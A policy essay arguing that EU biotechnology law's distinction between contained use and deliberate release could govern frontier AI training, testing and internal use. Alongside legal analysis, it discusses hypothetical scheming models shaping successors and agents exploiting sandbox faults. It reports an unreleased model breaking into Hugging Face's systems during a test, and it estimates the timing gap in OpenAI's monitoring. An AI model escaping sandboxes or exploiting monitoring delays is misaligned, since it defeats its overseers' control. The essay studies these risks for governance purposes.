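# Treating the training and internal use of frontier AI models as contained use rather than release

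## Contained use and deliberate release in biotechnology law

European law divides work with genetically modified organisms into contained use and deliberate release, and regulates each under a separate directive. Contained use is work done under specific measures that limit the organism's contact with people and the environment, such as growing a modified bacterium in a sealed tank. Deliberate release is the intentional introduction of the organism into the environment without such measures, such as sowing a modified crop.

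Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also train and test a model, and often have their own staff use it, before any customer sees it. Product law usually begins to apply when a product reaches customers, but regulators could treat the earlier period as contained use, with stricter barriers for more dangerous models. Whether that would work depends on the exact legal terms, which carry more conditions than their everyday meanings suggest, and on what happens to a model between the first training run and publication.

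### How the split arose

In the early 1970s biologists in California learned to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether a gut bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus, for example, could infect a laboratory worker and spread. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers to postpone the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead, provided that the containment matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Containment included physical measures, such as safety cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as the use of weakened strains that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

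The US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of this research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment for permitted experiments and banned a few kinds outright, including the deliberate release into the environment of any organism that carried recombinant DNA. In 1978 the agency allowed for exceptions to the bans. In 1987 a company sprayed a California strawberry field with a modified bacterium meant to protect plants from frost, in the first authorised outdoor test of its kind.

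On 23 April 1990, the Council of the European Communities adopted separate directives on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms (Directive 90/219/EEC) and the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms (Directive 90/220/EEC). The European Parliament and Council have since replaced both. *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) now governs deliberate release, and *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) governs contained use. The 2009 directive largely consolidates earlier changes. The Belgian biosafety service's *EU Regulatory Framework*, on biosafety.be, lists six acts that amended or supplemented the 1990 contained-use directive between 1991 and 2001.

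### The two definitions

| | Contained use | Deliberate release |
|---|---|---|
| Where the definition stands | Directive 2009/41/EC, Article 2(c) | Directive 2001/18/EC, Article 2(3) |
| Organisms | Genetically modified micro-organisms, including viruses and animal or plant cells in culture | Any genetically modified organism except human beings |
| Activity | Modifying micro-organisms, or any activity in which the modified ones are "cultured, stored, transported, destroyed, disposed of or used in any other way" | "any intentional introduction into the environment" |
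| Barriers | "specific containment measures are used" | "no specific containment measures are used" |
| What the barriers are for | To limit the organisms' contact with the general population and the environment, and to give both a high level of safety | The same purpose |

Making human insulin in bacteria involves every activity named in the definition of contained use. Genentech and the City of Hope research hospital, both in California, first got *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, to make human insulin in 1978, and patients have been able to buy insulin made this way since 1982. A scientist inserts the human insulin gene into the bacterium. The company stores frozen vials of the new strain and transports a few to a second plant. Workers there thaw a vial and culture the bacteria in a steel tank, then break the cells open to extract the insulin, destroy any bacteria still alive and dispose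 of the waste. All of this is contained use as long as the containment measures hold at every step.

The insulin itself leaves the plant and enters the bodies of millions of people. Once it leaves, medicines law applies to it, not the contained-use directive. Under the directive, a micro-organism must be able to replicate or transfer genetic material, and a purified protein can do neither.

Some maize carries a gene from a soil bacterium and makes its own insecticide. Sowing it in an open field is deliberate release, because the farmer means it to grow among insects, weeds and other wild species, and nothing holds back the pollen. So was the seed company's small field trial years earlier. The Belgian service biosafety.be counts commercial growing, field trials and some clinical trials as deliberate release. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted softer rules for some gene-edited plants.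 As ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* (2026) explains, regulators will treat a plant much like a conventional crop if ordinary breeding could have produced the same change. This maize does not qualify because its added gene comes from a bacterium.

### Measures decide, and the place does not

Neither definition mentions a building, and the one in the contained-use directive covers transport. The insulin strain can therefore travel in a van on a public road and still be in contained use, although most of the directive's detailed duties do not apply on the way. The Irish EPA's *Contained use of GMOs* says barriers can also be chemical, such as disinfectants, or biological, such as nutritional requirements. A strain that needs a nutrient found only in the tank will starve outside it, so that need counts as a containment measure. A sealed tank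 is optional for industrial processes in the lowest of the directive's four risk classes.

Work done indoors or on a company's own premises can still count as a release. If a laboratory throws out live modified bacteria with no measures to limit their contact with the outside, the preamble to the contained-use directive places that disposal beyond the directive's scope, and the law on deliberate release may apply instead. Some clinical trials count as releases even though they take place in hospitals, because a patient who has received a modified virus may shed it and will eventually go home. In 1985 the company that later sprayed the strawberry field injected its bacteria, without a permit, into trees in the open air on the roof of its own offices in Oakland. The US Environmental Protection Agency treated this as an outdoor test and fined the company the following year.

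An organism can remain in contained use after it is handed to someone else. The release directive defines "placing on the market" as making an organism available to third parties, for money or free of charge, but it excludes several cases, including the supply of modified micro-organisms for contained use. This exclusion also covers supply by culture collections, which are libraries of living strains. The insulin company can therefore send its strain to a university on the other side of Europe, as long as the university also keeps the bacteria behind suitable containment measures.

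The definition of contained use also specifies that the contact to be limited is contact with the general population and the environment. A technician who handles the strain every day is exposed to it, but that does not make the work a release. The directive deals with workers separately, by requiring the operator (whoever is responsible for the contained use) to keep workplace exposure as low as reasonably practicable. The measures must "limit" outside contact but need not eliminate it, and how far they must limit it depends on the danger. For example, the directive requires operators to minimise the spread of aerosols, the fine droplets that can carry microbes through the air of a laboratory, at containment level 2 and to prevent it at levels 3 and 4.

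The boundary between contained use and deliberate release is unclear because field trials usually include some measures that limit contact. The seed company may plant a buffer strip around the maize or cut off the flowers before they shed pollen. A very literal reader could conclude that such a trial is not a deliberate release at all. The more natural reading takes the two purposes in the definition together, so that a measure counts as containment only if it both limits contact and provides a high level of safety. A buffer strip limits contact to some extent but hardly provides a high level of safety. Still, "high level of safety" is a judgement, and the release directive itself describes reducing containment step by step, which makes sense only if containment comes in degrees, even though the law sorts activities into two categories.

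The two definitions also leave some cases uncovered. A deliberate release must be intentional, so bacteria leaking from a cracked tank do not qualify. If the leak is significant and could endanger health or the environment, it counts as an accident under the European contained-use directive. A modified tomato plant in a sealed glasshouse is not a release either, because measures are in place to contain it, but the directive does not cover it because it applies only to micro-organisms. National law can cover such plants. According to the EPA, Ireland has extended its contained-use regulations to modified plants and animals.

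Once a modified micro-organism has consent to be placed on the market under the release directive, the contained-use directive no longer applies to its storage, culture or transport, provided that whoever handles it keeps to any conditions in the consent. A laboratory that grows an approved soil bacterium in a flask, for example, does not have to treat the flask as containment, because the authorities have already accepted that the bacterium may be outside.

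### The definition in the Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000, is a treaty on the movement of living modified organisms between countries. Article 3(b) defines contained use as any operation "undertaken within a facility, installation or other physical structure" that involves such organisms, as long as specific measures control them and "effectively limit their contact with, and their impact on, the external environment".

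Under this definition, the place matters. The insulin tank easily qualifies as contained use. The van on the public road is harder to classify that way, unless the sealed box in the back counts as a physical structure. A strain whose only barrier is its need for a rare nutrient would qualify in a laboratory but not in a field, however reliably it died without that nutrient. Under the European definition, one could at least argue that the field use was contained.

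Under the treaty, the measures must also limit contact "effectively". European law refers to measures that the operator uses in order to limit contact, and whether they are good enough depends mainly on the risk assessment and the tables of required equipment. Under the treaty's wording, a filter that has never worked would seem not to produce contained use.

The most interesting difference may be the treaty's word "impact". Suppose that the bacteria never leave the tank but a poison they make runs out through the drain. On a strict reading, this still counts as contained use under the European definition because nobody outside has had contact with the organism, although the European risk assessment does have to consider waste and effluents. The treaty's definition also covers the organism's effects on the outside, which include the poison. It does not name the general population, but the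 treaty as a whole takes risks to human health into account.

The treaty requires the importing country's informed agreement before the first shipment of a living modified organism for release. It waives this requirement for organisms destined for contained use under the importing country's own standards.

### What the Biotech Act would change

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a two-part package of biotechnology laws called the Biotech Act. The main part is a regulation, the *European Biotech Act* (2025), whose title names the six existing laws it would amend. Neither directive is among them, but the French watchdog group Inf'OGM objects that the regulation would still erode the release directive. Inf'OGM's *Biotech Act precaution sacrificed in the name of innovation* points to special regimes for veterinary medicines and to a planned category of advanced therapies that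 contain modified organisms of "no or negligible" risk.

The other part does amend the release directive. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would ease the marketing rules for modified micro-organisms not used in food or feed, such as biofertilisers or bacteria that clean waste water. The Commission argues that legislators designed the 2001 directive mainly for plants, and that microbial products develop so quickly that they may be obsolete before they reach the market. Under the proposal, consent to market such a product would no longer expire. A "low-risk" micro-organism would get a faster procedure if it is well characterised, belongs to a group that the European Food Safety Authority already presumes safe, and carries no added genes of concern. Its maker could also propose to skip environmental monitoring after the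 product goes on sale.

The proposal adds three definitions to the release directive but does not change the definition of deliberate release. It uses the contained-use directive's definition of "micro-organism", excluding animal and plant cells in culture, but does not amend that directive. Making insulin with modified microbes in a tank would therefore still count as contained use, and growing modified maize in a field as deliberate release.

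The proposal is not yet law. EU ministers agreed their position on the amending directive in June 2026, as Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported. Parliament voted in late November, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). Save Our Seeds, a campaign group that opposes the change, says in *GM microbes* (2026) that members of Parliament backed looser rules but kept monitoring for every authorised micro-organism, restored a review after ten years and narrowed the fast track. It says they also want member states to be able to ban products that the EU has authorised. Parliament, ministers and the Commission have scheduled their first joint negotiation for 7 December 2026.

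A deeper change could come later. In *Unlocking the potential of genetically modified microbial products in Europe* (2026), the industry association EuropaBio says it wants a second Biotech Act to contain a single regulation covering "both the deliberate release and contained use" of micro-organisms. That regulation could still keep the two categories apart, but they would no longer fall under separate directives, as they have in Europe since 1990.

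### The stages of a frontier model's life

The kind of AI model discussed here consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The program turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights to predict what should come next. Nearly all of the model's abilities are in the weights, which are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Running the model takes far more equipment than storing it, but anyone with the file and enough computers can do it, and every copy works as well as the original. A company can run thousands of copies at once from the same file, and ordinary use doesn't change the weights.

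Pretraining produces the first useful version of the weights. The developer collects an enormous body of text, code and often images. A training program shows the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next fragment, usually a word or part of one. The program then measures how much probability the model assigned to the actual next fragment, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of fragments, on many thousands of chips, for weeks or months. The model is predicting a fixed set of data, so it needs no contact with anyone during this time, and it has no means of acting on anything. The resulting model is good at continuing text but rather unreliable at following instructions.

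The next stage is **reinforcement learning with tools**, in which the model begins to act. The developer gives it a task, such as fixing a fault in a program. The model writes a command, software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes another. A model that works through a task in many such steps, with tools such as a browser or code execution, is called an agent. When the attempt ends, it is scored by a grader, which may be a set of automatic tests, another model or a person. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the kinds of steps that led to high scores more likely. Many copies do this at the same time, usually in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments meant to keep their actions away from other systems. The developer decides how closed a sandbox is. For example, a browser in a sandbox may open only saved copies of web pages, or it may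 reach the live internet.

**Evaluation** runs alongside training and continues after it. Developers save the weights at intervals and test the saved versions to see how capable the model has become and to look for dangers, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it deceives its users. Some tests give the model the tools that would make it dangerous, because testing without them would underestimate the danger. Outside testers sometimes get access at this stage, normally without receiving the weights.

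**Internal use** means that the developer's own staff use the model for tasks such as writing code, analysing experiments or helping to train the next model. It may begin before training ends and last for months before anyone outside the company hears of the model. Some models are only ever used internally. An internal agent can hold passwords and permissions much like an employee's, so it may be able to change the company's software or start new training runs. Internal use may also take place off the company's premises, because many developers rent computers from cloud providers, whose data centres then hold the weights.

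With **hosted access**, outsiders use the model through an app or a programming interface, which lets other software send it requests. They send text and receive answers, while the weights stay on computers the developer controls. The developer can record what people ask, block some requests, limit access to selected customers and withdraw the model. Many customers connect the model to their own tools, so it can be running as an agent inside thousands of other organisations even though the weights have not moved.

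**Open-weight release** means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. People can then run the model unmonitored on their own machines, train it further and remove the developer's safeguards. The developer can take down the download page but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

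## Which stages of a model's life would count as contained use

Training a frontier model, storing and copying its weights, running it, testing it and deleting it would all count as contained use under the proposal, as long as the developer keeps specific measures in place that limit the model's contact with the public and with outside computers and give both a high level of safety. Before starting, the developer would place each activity in one of four containment classes, put up the barriers for that class and notify the competent authority, a public body that would also carry out inspections. Activities in the two highest classes would need the authority's consent before they began. A developer that deliberately put the model in contact with outsiders without these containment measures would be releasing it, and would need permission under separate rules.

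### Translating the legal terms

The organism corresponds to the model's weights and any running copy of them. Weights pass a loose version of the replication test that the European Parliament and Council set for micro-organisms. They need something else to copy them, as a virus needs a cell. The environment corresponds to everyone outside the developer and every computer the developer does not control. A model's text and code output resembles the purified insulin.

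Contact needs more careful treatment for models than for bacteria. Bacteria can touch only what is next to them, so a sealed tank prevents both escape and contact with people. A model can stay in a locked data centre and still send emails, log in to a hospital's server or talk to a million people. Protecting the weights from theft doesn't stop an agent with a browser from doing these things. Before its work counted as contained use, a developer would need measures against both the weights getting out and a running copy acting at a distance.

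Nobody appears to have proposed applying the European distinction between contained use and release to AI models, so the classifications in the table are based directly on the wording of the two directives.

| Stage | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offline pretraining | Contained use | The model has no tools and no outside contact, provided the developer guards the weights |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Contained use in a closed sandbox, release on the open internet | The verdict depends on what the tools can reach |
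| Testing with safeguards switched off | Contained use, behind stronger barriers | The safeguards were one of the barriers, so the others must do more |
| Staff use | Contained use while the model can act only on the company's own systems | Employees are not the general population |
| Loan to an outside evaluator | Contained use if the evaluator keeps equivalent barriers | Supply for contained use does not count as placing on the market |
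| Hosted access | Release | The public deals directly with the model, although the weights stay put |
| Open-weight release | Release | Anyone can hold a copy, and the developer has no barriers left |

### Why each stage falls where it does

Pretraining counts as contained use even though there is no finished model yet, because the legal definition covers making a modified organism as well as using it. The developer must still take measures such as cutting the training computers off from the internet and restricting who can copy the saved weights. Restricting copies matters even though a model without tools cannot act on anything, because someone who stole the weights could supply the tools.

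Whether reinforcement learning counts as contained use depends on the sandbox. If the browser opens only saved copies of web pages, the model is in contained use. If the developer gives it access to the open internet, it can act on strangers' websites, and the developer has deliberately introduced it to the outside, even if the company considers this training. A filter that allows a short list of websites is harder to judge. Like the buffer strip around a maize trial, it limits contact somewhat, and whether it gives a high level of safety depends on what the model could do on the permitted sites.

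*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that developers often keep "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request, for their own research. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests is a little like the weakened strains that biologists favoured at Asilomar. Removing the refusals is like going back to the full-strength strain, which biotechnology law permits only behind stronger physical barriers.

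Staff use passes the test for the same reason a technician's work with the insulin strain does. But what the model can reach matters more than who instructs it. An internal agent that writes experimental code and starts training runs acts only on the company's own systems. If it can also email suppliers or log in to their computers, it is in contact with outsiders, even though everyone who directs it works for the company.

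The European Parliament and Council's exclusion for supply to other contained uses would fit supply to an outside evaluator, whether the evaluator receives the weights or tests the model remotely. The evaluator would need suitable barriers of its own, as the university that receives the insulin strain does.

Treating hosted access as release is the hardest classification to defend. Only the model's output leaves the developer's computers, so a company could compare itself to the insulin maker, which sells insulin but not the bacteria that produce it. But patients have no contact with the bacteria, whereas customers give the model instructions and may let it act through other software. The developer's filters and usage limits reduce harm, but they don't keep the public away from the model, because the company is selling access to it. Still, the developer can switch hosted access off, which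 nobody can do with pollen from a field of maize, and the rules for release should probably reflect that.

A released model could also return to contained use, as an approved organism does if its handler breaks the conditions of the marketing consent. Staff could use the public version of a model freely, but a version with its filters removed would need containment again. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide for companies that must report on internal risks, similarly defines internal use to include released models that staff run with "enhanced capabilities, expanded access, or reduced safety filters".

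Some of these classifications will be open to dispute, as some are in biology. The European Commission's *The experience of Member States with Directive 2009/41/EC* (2026) summarises national reports for 2022 to 2024, in which Croatia and Italy reported difficulty telling contained use from release in clinical trials. The Netherlands had the same difficulty with biofuel production and with modified microbes used as sensors.

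### The two rival approaches

Lawmakers could instead exempt everything before release as research. The European Union's AI Act already contains two exemptions of this kind. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and used solely for scientific research and development. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) reads the scientific exemption narrowly, so a model that also helps improve the company's products would not qualify.

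Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to separate scientific research from product research. REACH treats work with a chemical as scientific research only if it takes place "under controlled conditions" and involves less than one tonne a year. According to the EU chemicals agency, controlled conditions mean measures that minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment. This is close to contained use, because a laboratory gets the lighter treatment only if it has barriers. The limit on quantity is harder to apply to AI because, as Pistillo concedes, some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

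Calling work "research" does not show a regulator how dangerous it is or what separates it from the public. There is still a good argument for the research exemption, because most experiments on models are harmless, researchers change them from day to day, and a developer that had to file paperwork for every test of a dangerous ability might run fewer tests. Biotechnology law nevertheless has no general exemption for research. The European Commission found that research and development still make up most contained uses. In Belgium they accounted for 51% of notifications, against 36% for commercial work and 13% for healthcare institutions.

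The other rival approach counts internal use as deployment, so duties begin when staff start using the model. The AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo thinks this could reasonably cover a developer whose own European staff use an internal system, but regards the question as open. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) also found several American bills that define a deployer to include anyone who operates an AI system for internal use. In practice, the developer might have to write a report whenever it puts a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use, arguing why that is safe, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends.

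This approach rightly treats a model that writes the company's software as a working tool, not an object of study, and it may need little new legislation. Its main weakness is that it starts late, after the model has used tools in training and the company has tested it without safeguards. The starting point can also be hard to identify. For example, Anthropic put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 into provisional internal use while late-stage training was still going on, and more staff began using them over time.

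For staff use, "deployment" and "contained use" may differ only in which duties the law attaches. The contained-use approach adds more in the period just before staff use, when a model can already act but nobody yet relies on it for work. It also makes the barriers the main thing to check. Its drawbacks are a second set of rules and disputes over which set applies.

### Earlier borrowings from laboratory biosafety

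People who have applied biosafety to AI have mostly started from American practice. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the four biosafety levels in the main US laboratory manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. Writers on online forums have searched the manual for rules that AI developers could adopt. One suggested keeping dangerous systems inside the laboratory, grading them by risk, publishing a short risk summary for each model and repeating the risk assessment as the work goes on. A microbe's transmissibility might correspond to whether, and how fast, a model can copy itself.

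The same writer noted that laboratory workers have a personal reason to follow biosafety rules, because they may be the first to fall ill, while AI staff face no such immediate danger. A mainly advisory manual can therefore work for laboratories, but similar guidelines for AI may need the force of law.

Other researchers have graded the biological data that developers use to train models. Their scale runs from level 0, which covers the vast majority of such data and carries no restrictions, to level 4. The scale is named after the laboratory levels but is otherwise unrelated to them.

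Stix and colleagues, who came closest to the present proposal, studied how the United States controls dangerous products before sale. Laboratories must register before holding certain pathogens, and companies need a permit to test a new pesticide. A company test-marketing a new chemical must state how much it will make and how many people it may expose. Stix and colleagues drew on these limits when they advised AI companies to write rules on which staff may use an internal model, and for what. Under their scheme, companies make the decisions and need to act only when certain warning signs appear. The European directive requires more, since an operator must notify the authority before using any premises for the first time, even for work in the lowest class.

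*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, is about people who use AI in biology. It proposes requiring biosafety certification for access to models with high-risk biological abilities, and setting up a registry of incidents and near misses. These measures are meant to make biological work safe, not to contain the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety plans, does use "containment" for barriers around a model. It mostly means security measures that control access and, where the concern is losing control of a model, measures that confine an agent.

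### The argument in five premises

The case for treating the period before release as contained use rests on five premises:

1. A model can do serious harm before its developer releases it.
2. The harm travels through contact between the model and the outside, so limiting the contact limits the harm.
3. The developer can build barriers that hold.
4. The developer can match the barriers to the danger before the work begins.
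5. An outside authority can check the barriers.

A research exemption would be enough if models were harmless until release. Containment would give false comfort if harm did not depend on contact, or if the barriers leaked. The four classes would be guesswork if nobody could judge the danger in advance. Without outside checks, the public would have to take the developer's word on all of these points.

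### Can a model do serious harm before release?

Release does not make a model more capable, so a model that can break into computer networks a week after release could also do so a week before. Release changes how many people can direct the model and what they connect it to. The danger before release therefore depends on who inside the company can use the model, what it can reach, and how long the company keeps it in internal use.

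Internal use before release usually lasts weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. During this time, a model may have fewer safeguards than the public version and far more permissions. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal research agent might be able to modify the developer's production systems, which an outside customer's chatbot cannot do. Stix and colleagues add that companies have weaker incentives to make internal models safe, because customers will not see the failures, and that safeguards often make a model less capable.

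The worst scenarios concern AI research. Stix and colleagues worry about a scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. If the company used such a model to help build the next one, the model could gain control of more computers and shape its successor while appearing to work normally. They also fear that a company whose models improved very quickly in secret could gather enough power to threaten democratic institutions. These scenarios are hypothetical, and they call their picture of internal systems speculative because outsiders can see so little. The containment failures of 2026, including one that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, are a better place to look for evidence.

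There are also reasons to expect less harm before release than after it. The model has few users, and the company knows who they are and can monitor what they do. This largely removes misuse by strangers, one of the main worries about public models. Harm could still come from a dishonest employee, a thief, or the model itself. Such events should be rarer than misuse by the public, but they could involve the most capable version of the model, with the weakest safeguards.

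The premise is therefore convincing for a highly capable agent with tools or broad permissions, much weaker for offline pretraining, where theft is the main risk, and false for many small models. The proposal can accommodate these differences because the directive classifies activities rather than organisms, and class 1 exists for activities of "no or negligible risk". Training a small model offline could fall in class 1, while running an agent with access to the company's whole code base would belong in a higher class.

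### Objections to the other four premises

A model's effects, including harm, can reach people who have no contact with it. Elon Musk has written that the AI model Grok will read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. Kwon and Casper cite this as an example of internal use. The model would influence what all users see, even if they never interact with it. A model that helps to design its successor also affects everyone who later uses the successor. The nearest biological case is bacteria that stay in the tank while their poison runs out through the drain.

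Treating a stage as contained use assumes that the developer can build barriers that hold. Unlike bacteria in a tank, a capable agent may search for a fault in its sandbox and use it, perhaps only because that is the quickest way to finish a task. In biology, none of the 29 countries in the European Commission's summary reported an accident between 2022 and 2024, but the legal definition of an accident leaves out insignificant releases, and several countries recorded minor leaks, power cuts and equipment failures. Hadshar (2023), in *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity*, judged the evidence that such standards reduce risk to be poor, partly because few of them require laboratories to report outcomes.

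An AI developer may struggle to match the barriers to the danger in advance. A biologist who moves one well-understood gene into a familiar bacterium can usually predict the result, but a developer learns much of what a model can do only by training and testing it. Stix and colleagues warn that some abilities may be discovered only in everyday internal use. Internal models also change more continuously than public ones, as Kwon and Casper note, because no customer depends on a stable version. Under the directive, an operator who is unsure of the class must normally apply the stricter measures, and any operator must review the assessment at once if the class no longer fits. These rules partly address the problem, but someone still has to specify the measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised Anthropic for describing the containment of its latest models at the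 time more as a set of outcomes than as precise requirements.

*An outside authority can check the barriers.* Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee internal models, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. Users, researchers and journalists can examine a public model but not an internal one. The directive avoids this problem by requiring inspections and making operators notify the authority before they begin. European inspectors have still found operators who started work without notifying anyone, or who used facilities that the authority had not approved for the required containment level. Some authorities also reported staff shortages.

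Inspecting AI developers would also be difficult because a developer can change an agent's permissions with a single command after the inspector leaves. A commenter in a forum discussion of high-containment laboratories suggested a safeguard that might at least help with the records. Each laboratory would regularly publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its records, a short code that would no longer match the records if anyone altered them later.

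## Sorting training and internal use into containment classes

Biologists who work under the contained-use directive grade the danger of an activity before they start it, and the grade determines which barriers they build. AI developers could follow much the same procedure for a training run or a new internal use. But they may not know what a model can do until they have trained it.

### How biologists assign a class

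Under Annex III of the directive, the operator first looks for harmful properties in each part of the modified organism. For the insulin strain, the parts are the gut bacterium that receives the gene, the human gene, and the vector, usually a small ring of DNA that carries the gene into the cell. The operator then checks the finished strain, because a combination can be more dangerous than its parts. Disease in people, animals or plants counts as a harm, and it is more serious if there is no treatment. The operator must also consider whether the organism could establish itself outdoors or pass the inserted gene to other organisms.

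European law on the protection of workers sorts natural microbes into four risk groups by their likely effect on a healthy adult, so the operator can look up the parent organism rather than assess it from scratch. The group only provisionally indicates the class, because the modification may have changed the organism. As a rule, an activity belongs in class 1 only if the parent organism, the inserted gene with its vector, and the finished organism are all unlikely to cause disease. A weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* with the insulin gene easily meets this test, but the same strain with the gene for a powerful toxin might not.

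The operator then considers how severe each harm would be and how likely it is. Annex III gives no formula for combining the two. The activity and its surroundings can also raise or lower the risk. A bacterium that kills orange trees poses less risk in a laboratory in Finland than in one in Valencia. Injecting a microbe into animals, or using equipment that produces aerosols, can be riskier than keeping the same microbe in a closed flask.

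The operator chooses the barriers before arriving at a class. The definitions of the classes also refer to containment levels. Class 3, for example, consists of activities of moderate risk, "for which level 3 containment is appropriate". A class is therefore a judgement about how strong the barriers need to be, and it means little without a list of barriers for each level. An operator who is unsure must use the stricter measures unless the competent authority agrees that there is enough evidence for weaker ones.

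### What the four levels require

Annex IV contains the lists. There are separate tables for laboratories, glasshouses, animal units and other premises such as factories. These are five of the requirements for laboratories:

| Requirement | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
| Killing modified organisms in waste | Optional | Required | Required | Required |
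| Laboratory separate from other areas | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Fine particle filters on the air | Not required | Not required | Outgoing air, for most work | Incoming and outgoing air |
| Entry through an airlock | Not required | Not required | Optional | Required |

Level 2 mainly controls access and waste. Level 3 also separates the room and its air from the rest of the building. At level 4, several optional measures become compulsory, and staff must change all their clothing when entering and leaving. No requirement weakens as the level rises, so an operator in doubt can safely choose the higher level.

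The tables leave some room for judgement. "Optional" means the operator decides case by case, based on the risk assessment. With the authority's agreement, an operator can also leave out a measure or combine measures from two levels. Still, most entries are physical things an inspector can look at, such as a door or a filter.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published its AI Safety Levels in 2023, as part of a policy on when it would train and release more capable models. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the original scheme. Level 1 covered narrow systems such as chess programs, and level 2 covered the general-purpose models of the time. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased risks such as biological weapons, or showed a limited ability to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic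 had not yet defined level 4 and above in detail. It planned to test a model each time the computing power used to train it had grown fourfold.

Unlike the directive, which grades the activity, these levels graded the model. Anthropic set separate measures for storing a model and for deploying it, but based both on a single judgement of what the model could do. Kasirzadeh also points out that biosafety levels stop at 4, while Anthropic's scale had no upper end. The strictest safeguards could therefore be postponed to levels that nobody had defined. Several models that are each below a threshold might also exceed it together.

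Anthropic has since moved away from fixed levels. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The third version of its policy, from February 2026, relies mainly on regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap, and drops the company's pledge to stop training more capable models if their safeguards were not ready.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

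OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat.

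In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful security flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general instruction.

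Most of the safeguards that OpenAI requires at its High threshold are conditions for deployment, which in biotechnology terms is release. The company must have safeguards against misuse before it offers outsiders a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity. Some duties begin earlier: it must protect the weights of a High model during development and, for cybersecurity only, have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

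The Critical threshold is closer to contained use, because it requires safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. But the 2025 framework did not specify those safeguards, whereas the directive's table lists the containment measures for level 4. In all three areas, the framework committed OpenAI to halt further development until it had worked them out.

Even the safeguards for High models were loosely defined. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the framework specified no level of assurance for them and so was not much of a commitment. The criticism is fair, but a company that specified every measure in 2025 would probably have had to rewrite the list within a year, whereas biologists can keep the same filters for decades because microbes do not get better at passing through them.

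### The rules of August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. A few weeks earlier, a different unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

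OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the new rules. Work that runs code written by a model now needs stronger sandboxes. OpenAI also added controls between riskier work and the internet, designed so that a breach at one point would not be enough to reach the internet. The strictest measures apply to Astra and to all hacking-related work with any model.

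OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, a suspicious agent could keep going for about an hour, which is long enough for a fast hacking agent to do a lot of damage.

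OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored model (its inference compute). An agent that needs 1,000 chips would need about 200 more for its monitors. The figure varies widely between tasks, and it is not a share of the company's total computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls it "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it.

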